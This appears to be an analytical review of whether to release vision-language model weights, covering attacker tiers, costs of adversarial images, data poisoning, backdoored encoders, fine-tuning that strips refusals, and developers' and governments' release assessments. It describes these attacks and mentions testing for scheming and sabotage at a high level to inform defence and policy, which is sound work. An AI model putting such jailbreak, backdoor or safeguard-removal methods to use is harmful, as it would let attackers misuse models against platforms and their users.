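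Staged release would let a developer watch how people use a model before giving up control. In a split deployment, users run most of the model themselves, but some layers stay on the developer's server. The two parts must exchange data for every token, or for every denoising step in a diffusion model, which slows generation. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and research on small models suggests this is easy when few layers are hidden. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without reading its weights, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters. The VLMs in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which are small by current standards, have about 7 billion.

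## Who the attackers are and what release adds for each

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people have the hardware and skill to retrain it. A threat model that specifies only an attacker's access therefore groups very different people together. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, with tiers based on research into terrorism, biological weapons and computer crime.

| Attribute | Tiers, from least to most capable |
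|---|---|
| Technical skill | Uses existing chat interfaces; runs their own copy of a model; builds tools and workflows around it; changes its weights; makes breakthroughs beyond known methods |
| Domain knowledge | None; can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can carry it out and solve problems alone; has intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster; a few people with an informal leader; a group with defined roles; an organisation with central command; an institution that keeps its knowledge when members leave |
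| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources that someone else controls; purpose-built facilities of their own; large, lasting facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000; $1,000 to $50,000; $50,000 to $1 million; $1 million to $10 million; over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

A full description gives a tier, or a range of tiers, for every attribute. In one of Zhang's examples, a researcher trained in microbiology works alone for several months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. In another, five criminals with up to $1 million want a payoff within a week. Both could be called "moderately capable", but a safety test would have to measure different things for each, because the researcher mainly needs help with planning and the criminals need information about their target.

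The tiers are easy to misapply. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for technical skill, which covers people who run their own copy of a model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, who belongs in the first tier.

Developers often describe attackers much more vaguely. Zhang collected the descriptions in twelve AI developers' safety policies, covering computer attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The start-up Magic's was among the most specific: an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies used terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field. According to Zhang, major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek have published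 little about the attackers they expect, although they can't withdraw a released model if they misjudge those attackers.

Zhang designed the taxonomy for people who misuse a model to cause harm elsewhere, and it fits attacks on the model itself less well. Computing an adversarial image requires gradients but changes no weights, so it falls between two tiers of technical skill. Someone who only runs published attack code may need only the second tier of skill. The taxonomy also omits the attacker's position, such as whether they can place an image on a page that a shopping agent will read.

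### What each attack costs

The computing needed for the attacks described so far ranges from minutes on a home computer to a small data centre.

| Attack | Computing or data in published work | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image for a closed model | One consumer graphics card, about four minutes per image | A way to show the image to the model |
| Altered image computed on the target's own weights | One 80 GB card for models with 8 to 13 billion parameters | The target's weights |
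| Poisoned training examples | 30 to 700 examples | A developer who trains on them |
| Backdoored vision encoder | About eight hours and 27 GB of graphics memory | People who build on the altered encoder |
| Removing a small model's refusals | 80 examples, or tens of dollars of fine-tuning | The model's weights |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro | More than 35 cards with 80 GB each | Engineers who can train across many machines |

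The four-minute figure comes from O-Attack, the transfer attack that succeeds on most closed models tested. Nie and colleagues also ran a quicker version that compares fewer random crops of the picture at each step. It took 86 seconds per image and succeeded 71.7% of the time on six models, against 81.4% for the full version. Researchers often use more expensive equipment than an attacker would need. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), for example, describes a similar attack run on an 80 GB Nvidia H100.

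Zhang puts the price of an H100 at roughly $40,000, so the 35 cards needed just to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would cost about $1.4 million. Renting them for a few days would cost far less. Nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe that Zhang used to set the money tiers cost less than $50,000. Those plots date from 1994 to 2013 and are weak evidence of what fraudsters or governments can afford.

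Computing expense is also a poor measure of what an attack requires. A poisoner may spend almost nothing on computing and then wait months for a developer to use the poisoned data, with no guarantee that anyone will.

### How one attacker can equip the rest

The cost of fine-tuning suggests that the largest open models mainly help attackers who already have substantial resources. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They also give the main reply, which is that a professional team can publish a modified copy for ordinary users. The cost of tampering therefore matters most for whoever does it first.

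10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measures how such copies spread. A search of Hugging Face covering January 2024 to early March 2026 found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. Other users had repackaged them 8,164 times in compressed formats, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. The average was 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 models were repackaged about 1,800 times.

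Most people who removed safeguards did not spread the results, and only 24% of them also repackaged models. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but removing an account or an original doesn't remove copies that others have posted elsewhere. Producing an original also takes less skill than it used to. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338.

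These figures count repositories, so the same weights may be counted more than once. A language model classified the repositories. The figures cover modified language models in general and don't show how many VLMs people have altered.

Someone who downloads a modified copy still has to run it. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits laptops and home graphics cards, while Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for either. But a company can host a modified model and sell access to it. 10a Labs describes one such company that offers an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens, so its customers need neither skill nor hardware.

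### Marginal risk

Attackers already have other tools, so the total harm they could do with a model overstates the effect of releasing it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argue for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to what closed models and existing technology already allow. The right-hand column applies the six steps of their method to a developer deciding whether to release a new VLM, where the concern is that users will alter banned pictures to get them past a platform's moderation model.

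| Step | Applied to altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A user with one graphics card makes a violent picture look harmless to the moderation model |
| Assess the existing risk | Users can already compute such changes on public encoders |
| Assess existing defences | The platform also has specialised classifiers, user reports and matching against known images |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Test whether adding the new VLM to the attacker's surrogates raises the success rate |
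| Consider how easily defences could improve | The platform could use a more robust encoder, at some cost in accuracy |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | The platform might adopt the new VLM itself, which would give attackers its moderation model's exact weights |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse. They found six insufficient by themselves to establish that open models had increased the risk, without calling them wrong. They also judged the marginal risk in two cases of their own. It was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open generators let people without editing skills make them of a chosen person, and the models could run on a phone.

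The judgement on software flaws dates from early 2024 and depends on the models of that time. Its authors knew of no case of an attacker successfully using an open model for this purpose. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a leading closed model on simulated network attacks, so a developer can't rely on the earlier judgement.

One objection to marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Suppose that each release raises the risk by 5% over the level before it. After n releases the risk is

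R_n = R_0 × 1.05^n

and after 20 it is about 2.65 times the original level, although no single release added much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Better defences can keep the total down, but only if they improve as fast as the models.

A fixed limit would also address a problem that arises when several developers have equally capable models. Each can say that its own release adds no risk because another developer will publish a similar model anyway. If they all reason this way, all the models are released, and the combined increase in risk may be large.

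Another objection is that researchers don't agree on the baseline. Zhang writes that without a shared description of the attacker, each study measures "a delta against a different zero". In a 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. The trial measured what AI adds to internet search, and its models included closed ones such as OpenAI's o3, so it doesn't show what publishing weights would add. To measure that, the comparison group would need access to the same model through a hosted service with its safeguards on, as well as to existing open models.

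### Five attackers with and without the weights

In this comparison, "withheld" means the developer sells access to a new VLM but keeps its weights private. Models that are already public stay public.

| Attacker | Weights withheld | Weights released | What release adds | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacker | Must use other models or queries | Has exact gradients for every unchanged copy | Much for jailbreak images, less for false descriptions | Measured for jailbreak images, pieced together for the rest |
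| Holder of a similar model | Has no public parent of the private versions | Has the parent of every private version | A moderate amount | Tests on small models |
| Attacker of closed models | Has many public encoders | Has one more surrogate | Little | Measured with a similar encoder |
| Poisoner | Can corrupt training data | Can also alter and share the finished model | Little for poisoned data, potentially much for altered copies | Mostly judgement |
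| Tamperer | Has older open models and perhaps a fine-tuning service | Can change anything and keep the result | Depends on how far the model surpasses existing open ones | Ease measured, harm judged |

How much a gradient attacker gains from released weights depends on the attacker's goal. Withholding the weights would block most jailbreak images, which in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests rarely worked on models other than those used to compute them. It would do much less against images that make a model describe them falsely, because these already transfer well from public encoders. The weights probably also help a great deal when the attacker needs an agent to write an exact command, but the agent experiments that measured this mostly used the target model's own weights to compute the image.

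What attackers gain from release also depends on what the model's users would run without it. If a shop that would have run the new VLM chooses a different open model, attackers can compute adversarial images on that one, so withholding the weights doesn't protect the shop. Withholding them does protect the shop if it pays for a closed service instead. There appear to be no data on how often companies make each choice.

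When the weights are withheld, companies can make private versions of the model only through the developer's service, where attackers can't compute gradients. Release lets attackers compute gradients on the base model behind every private version. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products at once. By a lenient measure, the SEA images usually still worked after safety fine-tuning, but a similar method did much worse in a stricter test. The "moderate" rating is a judgement between those results, and a test on a large current model could change it.

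Release adds least for someone attacking a different company's closed model. Transfer attacks mostly use CLIP encoders, which have been public for years and would stay available even if a new VLM were withheld. Nie and colleagues found that adding a fourth CLIP encoder to O-Attack's three, a change similar to one more release, raised average success on six models only from 81.4% to 82.2%.

A new VLM might add more than another version of CLIP, because it may represent pictures differently. Some recent attacks include a small open VLM, InternVL3-1B, among their surrogates. One of them, MPCAttack, averaged 69.7% on the same six models, which is lower than O-Attack's average with CLIP alone, though the methods differ in other ways. The main exception would be a developer that releases an open model with the same vision encoder as its closed product, because attackers could then compute false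 descriptions on the closed product's own encoder.

An attacker who wants to poison the new VLM's original training data has to act before the developer decides whether to release the model, so release doesn't help with that attack. Release may help the attacker poison later rounds of training, because they can then design poisoned images using the exact encoder that other companies will fine-tune. If the developer used a public encoder, the attacker already had access to it before the release.

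The larger change is that the poisoner can plant a backdoor in the finished weights and share the altered copy. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many people, which gives any one person more chances to insert a backdoor and makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The concentration that 10a Labs found adds to this risk because someone who took over one of the busiest repackaging accounts could reach many users, though it doesn't show that any of those accounts has spread backdoors. Experiments show that altered encoders work, but nobody knows how many are in circulation.

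Release gives a tamperer whatever capability the new model has beyond the best open model already available without safeguards. If the new model is no more capable, release adds almost nothing, because the tamperer can already download thousands of modified models. Tse and colleagues say that developers should therefore measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, since the model's behaviour as released understates it. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger.

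Withholding the weights doesn't entirely prevent tampering. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed safeguards from closed models through their fine-tuning services, although the provider keeps control of the altered model.

Withholding a model's weights may also only delay the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so another developer may soon publish something equivalent. A delay of several months is useful if defenders spend it fixing software or improving filters. A delay may do little to prevent fake sexual images, since Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep misusing generators that are already public.

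### What release gives defenders

Releasing the weights gives defenders many of the same powers as attackers. An outside team can try the same attacks and find weaknesses that a hosted service would hide. Tse and colleagues note that tests which only send inputs to a model give a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Altering the model gives a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

Organisations can also run an open model on their own computers, which lets a hospital keep patients' scans private or a security team investigate an attack without relying on an outside provider. Researchers can return to the same version years later. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire models, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Tracing a bias or a backdoor to particular training examples requires the training data as well as the weights.

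Equal access can still leave defenders at a disadvantage. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful method while a defender must guard against all of them, and cites an early survey of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in computer security, at least in the short term. Defenders face a similar difficulty with adversarial images. Public CLIP encoders made both the transfer attacks and the robust encoders possible, but an attacker can use a new method the same day, while a platform that adopts a robust encoder has to rebuild its system and accept lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

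A release's benefit to defenders also depends on what they can already do with other open models. Someone studying adversarial images in general can use LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, so one more open model may add little to that research. But a company that wants to know how well Kimi K3.1 Pro withstands a gradient attack needs the model's weights.

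## How developers and governments decide whether to release weights

Developers have no common standard for when to publish a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions. Still, the developers who have explained their decisions follow roughly the same steps in the same order. They name the attackers they are worried about, test the model with the changes those attackers could make, and compare the results with what is already available. They then weigh the benefits of openness and decide whether to publish the weights, open access in stages or keep the weights private.

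Developers choose their tests based on which attackers they have in mind. A developer concerned about novices will type harmful requests into the finished model, while one concerned about a well-funded team will retrain the model first and may get very different results. If a developer leaves an attacker out at the beginning, none of the later steps will measure what that attacker can do.

### Why an irreversible decision needs a wider margin

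A developer can publish a private model at any time but can't make a published model private again. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model brings a benefit b each month for T months. With probability p it turns out to be dangerous, in which case it also does harm h each month. If the developer hosts the model, it notices the danger after m months and withdraws the model. The expected values are

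published weights: bT − phT

hosted model: (1 − p)bT + p(b − h)m

With invented values of b = 1, h = 50, T = 24 and m = 2, publishing the weights is better than shelving the model only if p, the chance that the developer is wrong, is below 2%. Hosting the model is better than shelving it if p is below about 20%. The threshold for hosting is higher because the developer can still withdraw the model.

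The calculation assumes that both options bring the same monthly benefit, which favours hosting because open weights allow some uses that a hosted service doesn't. It also leaves out what the developer learns from a few months of hosted use, which may show that p is low enough to justify publication. This is the basic argument for opening access in stages.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models, because safety training is the only protection left after release and nobody can be sure it will survive further training.

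### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model handles only text, so the results of its assessment don't apply to attacks through images. But the assessment method has influenced later assessments, including one of a multimodal model.

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the model as released, while a determined attacker will alter it. They assume an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who can collect specialist data but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The budget falls in the fourth of five tiers on Zhang's scale of attackers.

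OpenAI's team then simulated this attacker with what they call malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss with a web browser on public and in-house data. It fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into published protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They compared the trained model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

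| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
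| TroubleshootingBench | Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

OpenAI ran four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and it scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Fine-tuning for computer attacks achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Without hints, every model failed every attempt on five simulated networks. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching a private copy of public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts,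 but so many attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might offer slightly more biological capability than existing open models, but "does not significantly advance frontier capabilities". They say their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, and that the paper doesn't make a final judgement on the risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

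The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do, because the team did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. When the team tested gpt-oss without fine-tuning or a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

However, the estimate of what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss may be too low, because the training sets were small and the supporting software was basic. Wallace and colleagues also did not add back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though they say doing so might have raised the scores further.

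The finding on computer attacks is also dated. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early and using tools poorly, and training on security puzzles did little to correct them. Newer models are much better at long tasks. A developer can reuse OpenAI's method but can't assume that fine-tuning would still add so little capability.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

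Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling in July 2026, a model that accepts text, images and sound and answers in text. It has 975 billion parameters, and even a compressed version needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). About two weeks after the release, the company explained its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

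Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling could make harmful abilities easier to use because it accepts images and sound, can be customised, or is easy to obtain.

The company's own tests had three parts:

- dangerous knowledge about computer attacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether the model could apply it in realistic settings
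- direct requests for harmful content, and the model's behaviour when it could use tools
- harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages, paired with harmless prompts that looked similar

The harmless prompts help distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses anything resembling it. Inkling and its smaller version, Inkling-Small, scored similarly to other open models in all three parts.

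Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested how it handled conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to get dangerous information about weapons and cyberattacks from the model. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected when it was being tested.

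Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to find Inkling's worst-case capabilities, and used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

In these tests, images and sound were mainly other ways to make a harmful request. This improves on testing text alone, since Gulati and Raval's experiments with Gemma showed that a fine-tuned model can behave much worse with pictures than with words. An attacker could also use Inkling's gradients to optimise an image or a recording against the model, but Thinking Machines describes no test of this. It also describes no test of whether such an input would work on another company's fine-tuned version, and no tests of poisoned data or backdoors.

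Such tests could give quite different results for images and sound. Inkling turns sound into discrete tokens, which would block gradients much as Chameleon's image tokens do. It passes images through a patch encoder, so an attacker would probably find images easier to optimise than sound.

The missing tests also affect the company's advice to customers. In the model card, the company acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests presented indirectly or as role-play, and recommends adding a filter such as Llama Guard. Llama Guard is useful against ordinary misuse, but its weights are public too, and Meta found in its own tests that slight changes to an image can get harmful content past the version that reads images.

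### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each explained one decision, while the framework that Tse and colleagues published for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 is meant to guide many. The framework applies to open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best available, and it sets risk thresholds by considering four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
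|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Use spreads to settings the developer can't see or control |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from attackers to human error | Every type of attacker gets the model at the same time |
| Enabling capability | Which abilities make a particular harm possible | The developer has to count whatever a well-resourced team could extract |
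| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders can use the weights, but have to move faster than attackers |

The deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability determine how much risk a release creates, and societal resilience determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and set no separate pass mark for any of the four dimensions.

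Suppose a model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software. A company that hosts the model can screen requests and close accounts, so the model may stay below the risk threshold. If the company publishes the weights, the same ability may put the model above it. If hospitals repair most of these flaws within a year, publishing the weights may become acceptable even though the model hasn't changed.

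A developer would find this framework hard to apply because it provides no scale for comparing a model's abilities with a society's resilience. Weights also reach every country at once, so a developer can't release a model only where hospitals have patched their software. Few capable models would pass if developers judged them by the least prepared country's resilience, but using the best prepared country's would put the others at risk.

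The framework also matches the amount of testing to the model's capability. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. This makes sense for dangerous knowledge, since a weak model gives an attacker little that isn't available elsewhere, but it works less well for attacks on the model itself. A small VLM with no dangerous knowledge could moderate posts for thousands of websites, and an attacker could still compute pictures that it fails to block.

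### Full release, staged access or withholding

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after mitigation. In the green zone, the model and the modified versions others could make from it pose acceptable risk, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it gradually. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't recall the weights, so other people have to adapt their defences.

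The think tank CFG also recommends a tiered approach, in which release would depend on whether a model of a given capability is safe to release under current conditions or needs additional safeguards first. A model that is too dangerous to release today may become acceptable once defences improve.

Thinking Machines describes several stages between a private model and public weights. Selected defenders can query the model early to find and repair flaws. Vetted defenders can fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers can examine its weights. The public can use a monitored version, which shows the developer what kinds of misuse to expect. The company says these stages need not end in releasing the weights, and that it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one to the next.

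Early access has already helped defenders. Anthropic let selected organisations use its closed model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Z.AI released its open model GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues report that security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, that wider access and an API followed, and that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. When Fasano and colleagues tested the released model, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Staged access can give defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make a model's refusals harder to remove.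 Both accounts come from interested parties. Z.AI helped write the first, a framework that presents its own release as an example, and the second comes from Anthropic, a competitor.

When a developer releases weights in stages, the review by vetted researchers is the most useful stage for countering adversarial images. The researchers can use exact gradients to compute such images, as later attackers will, and the developer can still replace the vision encoder before other companies build on it.

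Withholding the weights keeps the developer's controls in place but doesn't keep all of a model's abilities private. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from closed American models since at least late 2024.

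If developers can distill closed models into open ones, some of a closed model's abilities may soon appear in an open model. But distillation doesn't reveal the closed model's weights, so it doesn't give attackers the model's exact gradients. Withholding weights may therefore protect a model against adversarial images for longer than it keeps the model's abilities exclusive.

### Where governments stand

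A 2024 report by the NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, recognised that open weights bring more people into AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers and let users keep their data to themselves. It also warned of risks to national security, safety, privacy and civil rights.

By late 2026, much of the debate in Congress concerned where open models come from. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The chairmen compare these models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone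 companies bought because it was cheap and worked well, and that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace.

The chairmen argue that a model would be harder to remove than a radio on a mast, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also found that Chinese models may behave differently, or be less secure, in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. In threat-model terms, their concern is the developer as a supplier.

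Their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

One of the chairmen's examples is Airbnb, which uses customised versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models for customer support. The company runs them on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Attackers can download the original Qwen models and look for weaknesses that Airbnb's versions may have inherited. If one of these assistants reads guests' photographs, attackers could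 try attacks using images as well as text.

Replacing Qwen with an American open model wouldn't remove this problem, because that model's weights would be public too. A bill of materials would help more, since a company could use it to find out which of its products depend on a model with a newly discovered flaw. But if the list were public, attackers could also use it to learn which model to download.

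China's government promotes open models but has also issued guidance on their risks. The House chairmen write that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has advised developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about a model's risks and specify prohibited uses. Specifying prohibited uses gives honest companies clear limits, but it can't stop someone who runs a private copy from ignoring them.

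The European Union's rules depend more on a model's risk than on its origin. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act, developers of openly licensed general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

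Many ordinary adaptations probably don't go that far. A company that fine-tunes a VLM to read insurance claims may inherit a weakness to adversarial images without taking on a general-purpose provider's duties. Tse and colleagues also say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

### The arguments for openness and for restriction

Supporters of open weights worry that if only a few companies hold capable models, everyone else will depend on those companies' prices, rules and willingness to keep a model available. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models.

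Open weights also let people adapt a model to a language or profession that its developer has neglected. They help safety research too. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how superficial refusals are, and how easily an attacker can remove them, only because they could study open weights directly.

Supporters can also argue that the predicted harm hasn't appeared. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. But in October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to it. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

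The argument for restriction, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports in a cautious form, is largely that release is irreversible. A company that hosts a model can respond to misuse the same day, but a developer that underestimated the risk can do nothing once the weights are public. The House chairmen put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. An AI can find a software flaw in minutes, while a hospital or power company may need months to install the fix, so even a short delay in releasing weights can prevent harm.

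Supporters of openness often reply that a ban would be useless because anyone can copy a file. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that most people need either a platform to download the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can reach both. A ban on models that had failed a safety assessment would push them onto illegal markets, where few ordinary companies or users would look for them. The article concedes that US law can't easily reach companies and computers abroad, and proposes cooperation with other countries, especially China.

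The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a month is a short time and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer. The House chairmen also describe breaches of several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That case doesn't involve GLM-5.3 or show that the attacker would have failed with other tools, but it suggests that criminals have some use for open models.

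The two sides would agree more often if they knew how long a delay lasts and what defenders do with it.

### Do these procedures cover attacks on the model?

Nearly all of these arguments concern what someone could do with a model. The assessments have much the same emphasis.

| Attack | OpenAI's gpt-oss test | Thinking Machines' Inkling assessment | Concordia AI and Z.AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
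| Altering the model to extract dangerous knowledge | Main subject | Tested | Main subject |
| Harmful requests in images or sound | Not applicable | Tested | No specific test |
| Optimised images or sound | Not applicable | No test described | Mentions adversarial weaknesses |
| Weaknesses inherited by fine-tuned versions | No test described | No test described | Names the risk but sets no test |
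| Poisoned data and backdoors | No test described | No test described | Recommends checking training data and simulating planted backdoors |

The framework is the broadest, but adversarial images don't fit easily into it. Enabling capability concerns what a model can do for an attacker, while an adversarial image exploits the model's errors. Tse and colleagues mention adversarial weaknesses among the accidents that can spread from a popular model to the products built on it, which accounts for the scale of the problem but not for attackers who compute these images deliberately.

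Developers have a good reason to prioritize dangerous knowledge over altered pictures. Help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths, while an altered picture is more likely to cause a fraudulent purchase or let a violent post through. People also can't opt out of a biological attack, whereas companies that adopt an open model can decide whether to use it on pictures from strangers.

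The developer should still include the other attacks. It already has the weights and could, at modest cost, run a strong white-box attack on its own model at several perturbation budgets. It could then fine-tune the model in a few different ways and count how many of the altered images still work against the resulting versions. If the developer also sells a closed model, it should check whether the two models share a vision encoder.

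To judge the results, the developer would need a different comparison from the one that OpenAI and Thinking Machines used. It would have to ask whether the new model is easier or harder to fool than the models companies would otherwise use. A new model with a more robust encoder could even lower the risk if it replaced models that are easier to fool.

Poisoning is harder to cover in a release decision because a developer can check its own training data and any third-party encoder it used, but it can't test the altered copies that people will upload later. Publishing checksums for the official files helps, but anyone who downloads a fine-tuned version has to rely on its maker and on the platform that hosts it.
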